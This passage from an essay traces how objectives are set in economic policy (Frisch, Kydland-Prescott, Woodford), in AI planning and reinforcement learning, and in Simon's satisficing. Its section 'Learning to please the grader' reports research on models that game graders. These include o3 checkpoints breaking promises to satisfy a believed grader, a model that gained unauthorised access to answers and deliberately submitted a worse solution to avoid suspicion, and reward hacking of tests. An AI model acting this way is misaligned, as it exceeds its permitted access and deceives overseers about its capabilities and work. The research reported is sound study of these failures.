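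Palash judged each function by whether its plans kept unemployment and inflation within limits he thought acceptable. Graham and Lathrop had similarly tested their measures of error against the damping that engineers already liked.

### Frisch's interviews

Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel Prize in economics with Tinbergen in 1969, thought the way to learn a government's objective was to ask. Dekker, in *Entangled Economists*, credits Frisch with most of the theoretical breakthroughs in their long collaboration and Tinbergen with making them popular. This difference was visible in the late 1940s, when Frisch showed a United Nations employment commission his tables of possible and optimal policies. He later recalled that the members panicked at the waste of their time.

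Frisch (1965) describes his procedure in *Selection and implementation the econometrics of the future*. An expert first guesses the politician's preference function, then interviews the politician to improve it. At this stage the function should describe what the politician would choose if it were offered as a present, whether or not the economy could produce it. Frisch called this the "Santa Claus" form. The expert then computes the best plan, takes it back to the politician and asks, "is this what you want?" The politician says it isn't quite what he had intended, so they talk, the expert revises the function, and they repeat the process until the politician accepts both the function and the plan.

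The questions had to be very simple and come one at a time. Frisch agreed with a critic that a politician would be lost if an expert showed him a model with 450 dependent variables. He said he was relying on real conversations with leading politicians, including the head of India's government.

Suppose an expert guesses that a minister wants to minimise

unemployment² + w·inflation²

and asks her to compare 4% unemployment and 5% inflation with 5% unemployment and 4% inflation. If she doesn't mind which she gets, w must be 1. The function now answers questions that nobody has asked her. For example, it implies that she is indifferent between 5% of each and 1% unemployment with 7% inflation. If she clearly prefers one of these, the expert has to change the function. He can do this many times, but a few answers always have to stand for a great many choices that she hasn't considered.

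The interviews also depended on separating what policymakers wanted from what they believed about the economy. Koopmans pointed out that policymakers have their own ideas about how the economy works and won't give them up. Frisch replied that the expert must make them do so, as a doctor must get a patient's theories about his illness out of his head before treating him. This is hard to reconcile with Frisch's advice to his students to keep scientific statements strictly apart from value judgements. A minister who says she wants a balanced budget may value it for itself or may believe it prevents inflation, and the expert who decides which she means has some influence over her objective.

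In the discussion of Frisch's paper, the French economist Maurice Allais asked who had the right to decide. He objected that a single preference function gives some people the power to define it according to their own preferences, and he thought econometrics should stay neutral about policy. Frisch answered, in the *Study week* record, that politics was the only machinery anyone had yet invented for steering an economy. He said that some authority must decide in the end, and he took its existence as his starting point, "whatever its nature may be".

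This clearly states where an exogenous objective comes from and fairly describes an adviser's job. It doesn't answer Allais's question about legitimacy, because it applies equally to a parliament and a dictator. Frisch spent long periods in the late 1950s working on plans for Nasser's United Arab Republic. He also reported that ministers of agriculture, education and industry gave him different preferences. Arrow's theorem applies to a cabinet as much as to an electorate, so someone still has to decide whose answers count. One participant in the *Study week* suggested that the exercise had a more modest purpose, which was to make political differences clear and find workable compromises. Frisch's interviews seem better suited to that than to finding the best plan.

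Norway's Labour government held Frisch in high regard but took little interest in his models, which made him increasingly bitter. Economists kept working on the method. Leif Johansen, also at Oslo, returned to Frisch's contributions in *Establishing preference functions for macroeconomic decision models* (1974). Fifty years later, Dmitri Blueschke, Klaus Weyerstrass and Reinhard Neck cited him in a study of Slovenian fiscal policy, where they were still asking how to put policymakers' preferences into a usable form.

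Engineers and economists in London turned the last stage of Frisch's procedure into an algorithm. In *Iterative Respecification of the Quadratic Objective Function*, Rüstem, Westcott and colleagues (1979) start with a quadratic function, compute the best path for the economy, then change the weights and recompute until the path is politically acceptable. They weren't looking for a "best" set of weights. In the earlier example, a minister might reject a £1.2 billion worsening of the trade balance. The analyst would then raise w from 1 to 4 and offer her a worsening of £0.75 billion, which she could accept without ever having to say what w should be.

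Rustem (1983), in *On the formalization of political preferences*, presented this line of work as a contribution to Frisch's scheme, but Frisch hoped to end with a function that the politician would accept as her own. This work instead uses the function to produce plans for her to react to, much as control engineers used weights that they adjusted by cut-and-try. She has less to do, and each plan she sees is efficient under some set of weights. But because she approved a path rather than a rule for choosing paths, the final weights may not suit her after the next oil shock.

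### When people anticipate the plan

In the 1970s the staff of the US Federal Reserve worked with a model of several hundred equations and gave policymakers a book of simulations, a "menu" of what would follow from different settings of the policy instruments. Some economists wanted to replace the menu with a single recommended policy computed by optimal control, according to a passage quoted in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020). That computation requires a stated objective, which policymakers do not need when they choose from a menu.

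The best-known attack on the optimal control approach, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), assumed that all of Frisch's problems had been solved. There was an "agreed-upon, fixed social objective function", and policymakers knew the size and timing of the effects of their actions. Kydland and Prescott argued that even then, a government that picks the best action at each moment will fail to maximise the function if people can anticipate what it will do.

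One of their examples is a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for dams. But people build houses there anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, building the dams will be the government's best choice.

Their argument about inflation works the same way. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by a point for every point of unexpected inflation. The government would like 4% unemployment and no inflation, and minimises

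(unemployment − 4)² + inflation²

If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is 1%, which brings unemployment down to 5%. But people who know its objective can work this out, so they will expect inflation. They can be right only if they expect 2%, because that is the one rate at which the government has no reason to surprise them.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
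|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are taken by surprise | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2 |
| People anticipate the government's choice | 2% | 2% | 6% | 8 |
| A rule binds the government to zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 6% | 4 |

The government would do better to commit to a policy in advance. The committee that awarded Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004) considered this time consistency problem their key insight, and applied it to taxes as well as monetary policy.

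The loss function is the same in every row, so Kydland and Prescott are criticizing the model and not the given objective. In y = a·u + e, Theil's planner could treat e as something the government doesn't affect, like the weather. Here e includes people's expectations, which depend on how the government chooses u. Kydland and Prescott rely on the objective more heavily than Theil did, because they assume that the public knows it too.

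Their result implies that a client can get more of what it wants by giving the solver an objective that differs from its own. Suppose the government tells a central banker to aim for 6% unemployment, although it would really like 4%. He has no reason to create surprise inflation, so people expect no inflation, and the loss by the government's own function is 4 instead of 8. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed a milder version, appointing a banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

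Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory couldn't be applied to economic planning when people have rational expectations, meaning that they forecast as well as the available information allows. Chatelain and Ralf call this an overstatement, and note that the control theorists Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz had described the inconsistency in 1973, in work on games that unfold over time. In their view, Kydland and Prescott were mistaken to claim that a government using feedback could never be credible, and the mistake held back research on stabilisation policy until John Taylor's rule for setting interest rates succeeded after 1993. Chatelain and Ralf seem to be right that the conclusion was overstated. The example above shows that a government shouldn't choose afresh each year as if expectations were fixed, but the rule it should follow instead is still the solution to an optimisation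 problem.

### Deriving the loss from households

In the late 1990s Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford found a way to obtain the central bank's loss function without interviewing anybody. They began with a model household that enjoys consumption and dislikes work. Firms in the model can change their prices only now and then, so when there is inflation, some firms have raised their prices recently and others haven't. Similar goods then sell at different prices, people buy too much of some and too little of others, and they have to work more for the same satisfaction. Near zero inflation, the household's loss of utility is approximately proportional to

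inflation² + λ·(output gap)²

where the output gap is the distance between output and what it would be if every firm could change its price at any time. In the basic version of the model the weight is

λ = κ/θ

Here κ measures how strongly inflation responds to the output gap, and θ measures how readily shoppers switch between similar goods. Woodford's figures for the United States give a λ of about 0.05 when inflation is expressed as an annual rate, so a 1% output gap matters a twentieth as much as one percentage point of inflation.

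This improves on choosing λ by taste. Economists can estimate κ and θ from data, and somebody who thinks λ is too low can say which estimate is wrong. The squared terms are also better justified, because they approximate a stated utility function, though only while the economy stays close to the point of approximation.

But the objective still comes from outside. Frisch wanted the minister to supply it, and now the economist does, by choosing the household's utility function and deciding that policy should serve only that utility. The weight doesn't represent anyone's priorities either. If firms began to change their prices more often, κ and λ would both rise even if the household's tastes stayed the same.

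The most important choice is probably to have only one household. This avoids the comparisons between people that Robbins had excluded from science. It also means that in a recession everyone in the basic model works slightly fewer hours, rather than some people losing their jobs while others keep theirs. The very low weight on output depends partly on that assumption.

Central banks normally take their objective from a mandate rather than from such a model. The mandate ought to be simple enough for the public to understand and check. Economists use the household's utility to compare possible mandates, for example by asking whether households in the model would be better off if the bank paid more attention to output. A legislature can treat the answer as evidence about inflation and prices, but if it also cares about who is out of work, it will have to add that concern itself.

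## Goals and rewards in artificial intelligence

While Frisch and Theil were trying to express a government's wishes as a number, researchers in artificial intelligence mostly worked without numerical objectives. In their early problem-solving programs, the objective was a description of a situation, and the final situation either matched it or didn't. The field adopted numerical objectives from economics and operations research in the 1980s and 1990s, and developers now train the largest models on numerical rewards.

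### Working backwards from a goal

Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, with Herbert Simon of Carnegie, presented the General Problem Solver (GPS) at a conference in Paris in June 1959. The magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month. They had asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they wanted a program that solved problems the way the students did. They also wanted it to handle other subjects, so they separated the method of solving problems from the facts about any particular subject.

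To use GPS, the user describes a set of *objects* and the *operators* that turn one object into another. In chess, these are positions and legal moves. In the simplest kind of problem, the user also supplies a starting object and the object he wants. GPS then applies *means–ends analysis*, which Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The parent has to cover a distance, and his car can do that, but it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop to say he needs one. At each step he finds a difference between what he has and what he wants, then looks for something that reduces it. If he can't use that thing yet, making it usable becomes a new goal.

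One logic problem was to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". GPS finds that R is on the wrong side and applies a rule that swaps the two halves. It then finds "if … then" where the goal has "or", and looks for a rule that changes one into the other. The first rule it tries doesn't fit, and making it fit would mean removing a difference as hard as the original one, so GPS drops it. The next rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and one more swap completes the proof.

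Newell and his colleagues ranked the differences from hardest to easiest, so that GPS would remove the hard ones first. But this ranking only guides the search, and GPS has no measure for preferring one proof to another.

### Stacking blocks with STRIPS

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) applied means–ends analysis to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. The program describes the world with a list of logical statements. Each operator has a *precondition*, which must be true before the robot can act, a *delete list* of statements that the action may make false, and an *add list* of statements that it makes true. The objective is also a logical statement, called the *goal formula*.

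Toy blocks became the standard test for planners of this kind. Suppose a table has three marked spots. Block A stands on spot 1 with block C on top of it, block B stands on spot 2, and spot 3 is empty. The initial facts are:

ON(A, spot 1), ON(C, A), ON(B, spot 2), CLEAR(C), CLEAR(B), CLEAR(spot 3)

The robot has one operator, move(x, y, z), which takes block x from y and puts it on z:

- **Precondition:** ON(x, y), CLEAR(x), CLEAR(z)
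- **Delete list:** ON(x, y), CLEAR(z)
- **Add list:** ON(x, z), CLEAR(y)

The goal formula is ON(A, B).

STRIPS tries to prove the goal formula from the initial facts and fails. It then looks for an operator whose add list would let it finish the proof, and finds move(A, spot 1, B). This requires CLEAR(A), which isn't among the facts, so CLEAR(A) becomes a subgoal. Taking C off A would achieve it. If C goes on B, then B is no longer clear and A can't go there, but spot 3 works. The plan is

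move(C, A, spot 3), move(A, spot 1, B)

Any other plan that ends with A on B satisfies the formula equally well, including one that first moves C back and forth ten times. Fikes and Nilsson reported a mild case of this. The task was to turn on a light switch that was too high for the robot to reach. In the plan that STRIPS found, the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off again, pushes it to the switch, climbs onto it and turns on the light. They called this solution "interesting but non-optimal". The plan also leaves the box in a new place with the robot standing on it, and the goal formula is indifferent to both. (The real robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches.)

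Many later planners give each action a cost and look for the plan with the lowest total cost, which removes wasted steps but not side effects. Suppose a cake is cooling on spot 3. If the facts don't mention the cake, the plan crushes it because the model is wrong. The cake's owner can correct the model by adding INTACT(cake) to the facts and to the delete list of any move onto spot 3. STRIPS can then derive that the plan crushes the cake, but it still counts the plan as a success because ON(A, B) is true at the end.

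The owner could add INTACT(cake) to the goal formula. No plan would then satisfy the formula, because the robot can't get A onto B using only the other two spots. She is in the same position as Tinbergen's government with too few instruments. She has to give up the stack or the cake, and her goal formula doesn't rank them.

### What the checkers program could learn

Arthur Samuel's checkers program could not search to the end of the game, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found there. As Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, the score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the lead in pieces and the freedom to move. In the version that learned these weights, the sum had 16 features besides the lead in pieces. The program picked these 16 from a list of 38 and replaced those that turned out to be of little use.

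The program learns by comparing the score it first gave a position with the score it reaches a move later by looking ahead. If the first score is 6 and the later one is 10, the first was probably too low. The program then tends to give more weight to features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it.

Samuel saw a logical difficulty in having his checkers program judge its scoring system by using that same system. If the program could change every part of the system, its scores might come to agree with one another but have little to do with winning. Samuel kept the scores tied to the game by computing the lead in pieces separately and not letting the program alter it. He called the sign of this lead "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make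 it better at giving its pieces away.

Even in checkers, where the rules define a win, winning was not quite a sufficient objective. With two kings against one, almost every move still leads to a win eventually, and the objective didn't favor the quickest one. The goal given to STRIPS likewise didn't rule out the needless climb. Samuel fixed the problem in his checkers program by shrinking the score slightly for every move of delay, which made the program finish the games it was winning and drag out those it was losing.

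### The knowledge level

In 1981 Newell gave a general account of what it means to say that a machine or a person has goals. An engineer can describe a computer as circuits, as logic gates or as a program. Newell proposed another level above the program, the *knowledge level*, at which an observer describes an agent only by what it knows, its goals and what it can do. A single law connects these: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. For example, an observer can predict at the knowledge level that a woman will come to a restaurant because she knows where it is and said she would come, without knowing how her brain works.

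A goal at this level is a description of a state of affairs. Newell made explicit an assumption of STRIPS, that all actions leading to a goal are equally acceptable. He added that an agent will choose an action that serves two of its goals over one that serves only one, but he knew that this still left many choices open. His example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess has to signal to her lover which of two doors to open. She knows which door hides a tiger that will kill him and which hides a beautiful rival he will marry. An observer could know everything the princess knows and wants and still not know which door she chose.

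Newell rejected the reply an economist could give, that the princess has a utility function that determines her choice, because a function that ranks everything she might ever face already contains the choices it is supposed to explain. His objection is strong against anyone who infers a utility function from behaviour and then uses it to explain the same behaviour. But it doesn't help a designer, whose machine has to do something when its goals conflict.

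### Goals as partial preferences

In the 1980s AI researchers began to take uncertainty more seriously. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, attributes the success of probability theory in AI largely to *Bayesian networks*, a method developed by Judea Pearl and others for computing with the probabilities of many related facts. Probability also brought AI closer to statistics, control theory and operations research, whose practitioners were used to maximising or minimising an expected value. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, say that researchers in many of these fields had studied planning under uncertainty.

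Goals didn't fit well into this work because a goal formula can't express how much better a plan with a 90% chance of success is than one with a 60% chance and a lower cost. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman also complained that AI treated goals as absolute, and so could not express degrees of satisfaction or a preference for one goal over another.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, agreed that goals are not enough for choosing actions, but wanted to keep them because they make computation easier. For example, when CLEAR(A) is missing, STRIPS can go straight to the operators that would supply it, whereas a low score for the final situation doesn't indicate which operator to try.

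They solved this by defining goals in terms of preferences. To have a goal is to prefer outcomes in which it holds to outcomes in which it doesn't, other things being equal. The owner of the cake has two goals, so the outcome with both the stack and the cake is best for her and the outcome with neither is worst. Her goals don't determine whether she prefers a stack with a crushed cake or a whole cake with no stack. They only partly describe what she wants, and a utility function would complete the description. If she values the stack at 10 and the cake at 50, the robot should leave the blocks alone rather than crush the cake.

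This let a designer use whatever part of somebody's preferences she could state. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, looked for a language for comparing whole classes of outcomes. In such a language, a cook could state that she prefers dinners without meat, other things being equal, without ranking every dinner. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, thought strict goal satisfaction was too demanding a measure of success, but they too valued the structure that goals give a planning problem.

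The *Markov decision process*, which operations researchers already used, became the standard model. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action. The objective is to maximise the expected total reward, and dynamic programming can find the best action in every state. As Boutilier et al. noted in *Prioritized Goal Decomposition* (1997), the model can represent uncertainty, competing goals and ongoing objectives, such as keeping a battery charged.

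Suppose a robot earns 10 for getting A onto B. A quick attempt costs 1 and succeeds half the time, a careful attempt costs 3 and succeeds nine times in ten, and the robot can keep trying. If V is the expected total from the start, then

quick attempts: V = −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5V, so V = 8
careful attempts: V = −3 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1V, so V ≈ 6.7

Both methods eventually stack the block, so the goal formula doesn't distinguish them, but the rewards favour quick attempts. If every failed attempt also does damage that carries a penalty of 4, the values become 4 for quick attempts and 6.2 for careful ones, so the robot should be careful. The process now accounts for a side effect, but only because somebody noticed the damage and included it in the rewards.

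Russell and Norvig organised their textbook, first published in 1995, around this kind of agent. They defined a rational agent as one that does whatever it expects to maximise its *performance measure*, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. They also warned that a cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it picks up might make more dirt to clean. Newell had described agents by their own goals, but the textbook explicitly has an outside observer set the performance measure.

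### Whether a reward can express every goal

Reinforcement learning applies the same model when nobody has specified the probabilities, so the agent has to learn from experience which actions raise the total reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, claimed that any goal or purpose can usefully be treated as an attempt to maximize the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. This claim is now known as the *reward hypothesis*.

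David Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2021 by asking whether a designer who knows what behaviour she wants can always find a reward that produces it. They considered only *Markov rewards*, which depend on the agent's most recent experience, and found tasks that no such reward can express.

A demand for consistency can be a task of this kind. Suppose a robot patrols a loop with two junctions, and turning left or right at one doesn't affect how it reaches the next. The designer wants it to turn the same way at both and doesn't mind which way. A Markov reward gives a fixed number for each turn at each junction, so the totals for a patrol satisfy

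(left, left) + (right, right) = (left, right) + (right, left)

because each side includes all four turns once. If both patrols on the left of the equation earn the highest possible total, both patrols on the right must earn it too. Any reward that makes the two consistent patrols best therefore makes the inconsistent ones equally good. The designer can solve this by letting the robot observe which way it last turned and rewarding it for turning that way again.

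Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) thought that defining a goal by the behaviour it calls for leaves the agent too little to work out. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, they started instead from preferences over *histories*, records of everything an agent has observed and done. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and the designer can always construct a reward by rewarding each step by the amount it changes the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the entire history.

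A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two histories that could follow it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step t. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't enlarge or reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that, for any history h,

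u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the discounted total that a reinforcement learner maximises.

A cook can easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose she prefers lentil stew to an omelette for dinner, but prefers the omelette if she had lentils for lunch. No value of γ from 0 to 1 allows lunch to reverse her ranking of the two dinners. As with the robot, the solution is to include more in what the agent observes. If the record of each dinner includes what she had for lunch, the reward for dinner can depend on it.

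The other axioms also exclude some preferences that people hold. Someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates completeness, and some common forms of caution about risk violate independence. Bowling and colleagues settle the hypothesis by stating exactly what conditions a person's goals must meet for it to hold, and they extend the result to goals that belong to a designer instead of the agent. For most practical purposes, though, the hard part is obtaining the preferences the theorem starts with, because a designer seldom has preferences over every possible history.

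### What developers reward now

Developers of large language models use rewards from several sources. One is people's judgements. The developer shows people two answers to the same question and records which they prefer, then trains a separate *reward model* to give each answer a score r, so that

probability that people prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If one answer scores 1 point more than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The training usually penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because the scores are reliable only for answers similar to those that people have judged.

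The score also combines the preferences of people who disagree. If 60% of them prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one, the blunt answer scores 0.4 points higher. A model that only maximised the score would always be blunt. Like the economists' single household, the reward model hides the question of how to weigh one person against another.

For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checks to assign rewards. An answer earns a reward if it matches the known solution, and a program earns one if it passes a set of tests. This is close to a return to the goal formula, because all programs that pass earn the same reward, which doesn't depend on anything the tests leave out. A program may even pass by detecting the tests and returning the expected outputs, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

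Developers also write codes of conduct. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, which explains the reasons for its priorities and leaves much to the model's judgement. Like Frisch's interviews, these documents are attempts to record an authority's preferences, but in prose. To turn the prose into a reward, developers must have answers scored against it, often by another model. The effective objective then depends on how that model interprets the text.

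### Learning to please the grader

In all these methods, an automated process called a *grader* scores the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such training teaches a model to do what people intend or what it believes the grader rewards. The two usually coincide, so a developer can't tell which one the model has learned just by watching it work.

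The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

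| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on the information it had been given about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users' and leadership's preferences and didn't mention the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that the model was becoming more responsive to documents in general.

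The results don't show that o3 behaves this way as released, because these versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either copy's percentage alone.

Other models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

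This problem differs from the one in Wiener's bottle factory, which pursues exactly the objective its owner gave it. STRIPS also takes its goal formula as input and searches for a plan that satisfies it. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the reward function to the training procedure, and the trained model need not use it afterwards. The model has learned behavior that scored well, and aiming at the grader's approval can score as well as aiming at what the developer wanted. More varied training may not correct this, because a model that predicts each grader accurately will keep earning high rewards.

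### What remains of the three assumptions

The assumption that the objective comes from outside has held up best. Developers, the people who judge answers and the people who write tests are all outside the training procedure, which can't revise the rewards they supply. The assumption is weaker when models do the grading. A grader may be an earlier version of the model in training, and the two are then likely to make some of the same mistakes.

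How easily a reward can be separated from the model it trains depends on the kind of reward. A developer can use the same set of programming tests to train any model. A reward model is harder to reuse because it is trained on people's judgements of answers from particular models. A more capable model may write answers unlike any of those, and the developer then needs new judgements. A written code of conduct is easy to pass from one model to another, but what it requires depends partly on the model that interprets it.

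The assumption that the objective is complete still holds, but mostly in a formal sense. A reward model can score any text and so rank every answer, but its scores may leave out something that matters. Developers act as if they know this when they combine several kinds of reward, penalise large changes in behaviour and revise their codes of conduct. The assumption is safest where a check covers everything that anyone wants from an answer. A computer-checked proof of a stated theorem comes close, though a mathematician who also wants to understand why the theorem is true would have to ask for that separately.

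## Satisficing, or choosing without a maximum

STRIPS stops at the first plan that makes its goal formula true, even if a better plan exists. Herbert Simon thought people make many decisions in roughly this way. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed that a person sets a standard for what is good enough, which psychologists call an *aspiration level*, and takes the first option that meets it. A year later he named this procedure *satisficing*.

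### A payoff with two values

The theory Simon wanted to replace requires a person to know all her options, foresee what each could lead to, and place every outcome in a single ranking. He saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated. He suggested treating the limits on a person's ability to calculate as one of the constraints on what she can do, like her top running speed.

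Simon's simplest change was to let the payoff take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is satisfactory and take the first offer of at least that much. Simon discussed the objection that the seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that the seller may never get to choose between those two offers, because offers often come one at a time and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

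Simon also described the change in terms of linear programming. Instead of maximising profit, a planner can require it to reach some amount, which makes profit another inequality alongside the limits on resources. The best of the bakery's 60 possible plans earned £26. If the baker asks only for £24, six plans qualify and she can stop at the first one she finds. One of them, 6 cakes and 3 loaves, leaves enough flour and oven time for another loaf. A satisficer can therefore stop at a plan that she could have improved without giving anything up.

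Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon tried the method on two chess positions. He estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could follow about 10²⁴ possible sequences. By looking for clearly won positions, and then for a move that led to one, he could limit his search to fewer than 100. A player searching this way only has to recognise a win and doesn't need the score for every position that finding the best move would require.

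Simon proposed what he called a vague principle, that a person's aspiration level, her standard for a satisfactory option, rises when she easily finds satisfactory options and falls when she has trouble finding any. If she keeps failing, she eventually lowers it far enough for something to qualify. She may also look for options that nobody has offered her. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they couldn't compute. They were very reluctant to stick to the choices the problem allowed, and tried to invent safer ones.

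A standard that moves during the search is further from a given objective than a two-valued payoff is. Two people could start with the same standard and finish with different ones because one searches faster. Nobody could state the final standard without knowing how the search had gone, so the objective can no longer be separated from the solver.

### Several needs and no common scale

In a 1956 paper, Simon imagines a simple animal on a bare surface with a few scattered heaps of food. It can see a short distance, store some energy, and walk to any food it sees. Suppose each move brings 1,000 new spots into view and one spot in 10,000 has food. The chance of seeing no food on a given move is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. If the animal can search for 100 moves before it starves, its chance of finding nothing is about 1 in 22,000. It doesn't need to find the nearest food or the shortest path,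 because it can survive by wandering.

The animal can meet several needs in the same way. If it also has to drink, it explores until it sees something it is running short of, then goes to it. As long as it can store enough of each, it never has to work out how much water a meal is worth. The argument depends heavily on the surroundings, though. In a desert where the animal can reach either food or water but not both, it has to put one need first.

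People also find some of their wants hard to compare. Simon's example was a choice between jobs that differ in salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. He proposed a separate threshold for each of these, so that a job is satisfactory if it meets them all.

Thresholds avoid an explicit exchange rate between goals but can still lead to odd trades. Suppose a tenant wants a flat that costs at most £900 a month and is within 40 minutes of work. She turns down one at £600 and 45 minutes, then takes one at £880 and 35 minutes. She never had to decide what a minute of travel is worth, but she is paying an extra £280 a month to save ten minutes on the journey, which she might have refused to do if someone had put it to her that way.

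If no flat qualifies, she also has to decide which threshold to relax. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research since 1955, describes a procedure that Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published in 1962. The person ranks her aspirations, and the ranking determines which she adjusts next. This requires less than a full set of exchange rates, but she still has to do some of the comparison between wants that thresholds were supposed to avoid.

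There is some evidence that people choose like this. Artinger and colleagues cite an experiment that tracked shoppers' eyes as they chose between familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate threshold for each attribute predicted the data much better than a utility model did. However, shoppers lose little by ignoring trade-offs when they buy noodles, and they may weigh them more carefully when choosing a flat.

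### Satisficing as optimal search

Economists replied, with good reason, that a threshold can itself be the result of maximising. In 1961 George Stigler analysed the search for a second-hand car as an activity with costs and returns, and in the 1970s other economists worked out the best threshold for someone who sees offers one at a time.

Suppose offers for a house are spread evenly from 0 to 100, in thousands of pounds, and each costs the seller 0.5 to obtain. If he has an offer of r, the next one beats it with probability (100 − r)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives the expected gain from one more offer. The best threshold is where this gain equals the cost:

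(100 − r)²/200 = 0.5

which gives r = 90. The table shows how the seller does on average with this and other thresholds.

| Accepts the first offer of at least | Number of offers | Sale price | Cost of offers | Price less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 2.5 | 87.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 10 | 87.5 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 90 behaves exactly like this maximiser, so an observer who saw only their sales couldn't tell them apart.

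Simon knew this, since the appendix to his 1955 paper derives the best acceptance price for a house, six years before Stigler's article. The seller's best price today is what he can expect to get if he waits and sets the best price on each later day. If he receives one offer a day at no cost, always from the same range, and has to sell within four days, he should accept no less than 69.5 on the first day, 62.5 on the second and 50 on the third, and take anything on the fourth. So even a falling threshold can be optimal.

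Simon objected that the calculation requires "virtually complete information" about the probability of every offer on every future day. If the highest offer anyone will make is 80, a seller who has calculated a threshold of 90 and sticks to it will never sell. Simon expected a real seller to start high, watch the offers and adjust. A seller who starts at 90 and lowers his price by 5 after every ten refusals will eventually sell, but he will refuse 20 offers, at a cost of 10, before his price reaches 80.

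An economist could answer that the seller should first estimate the range of offers and then optimise. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon replied that such theories only add to the decision-maker's work, because he must also compute the costs and benefits of a better estimate. The economist Sidney Winter made the resulting regress explicit. Deciding how long to study the market is another search problem, with its own costs and probabilities, and so is deciding how carefully to solve that one. At some level the seller has to stop without having shown that stopping there is best.

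Because of the regress, nobody can optimise every step of a decision, but the optimal threshold can still be a useful guide. In the table, thresholds of 80 and 95 each cost the seller only 2.5, so a rough estimate of the market is good enough, and a satisficer who guesses a number in that range does nearly as well without any calculation.

Some optimal rules also need less information than Simon's seller did. If a known number of candidates arrive in random order, an employer maximizes her chance of hiring the best one by rejecting the first 37% and then taking the first who is better than all of them. She doesn't need to know how talent is distributed, but the rule assumes that she would be satisfied only with the best candidate, which is seldom true.

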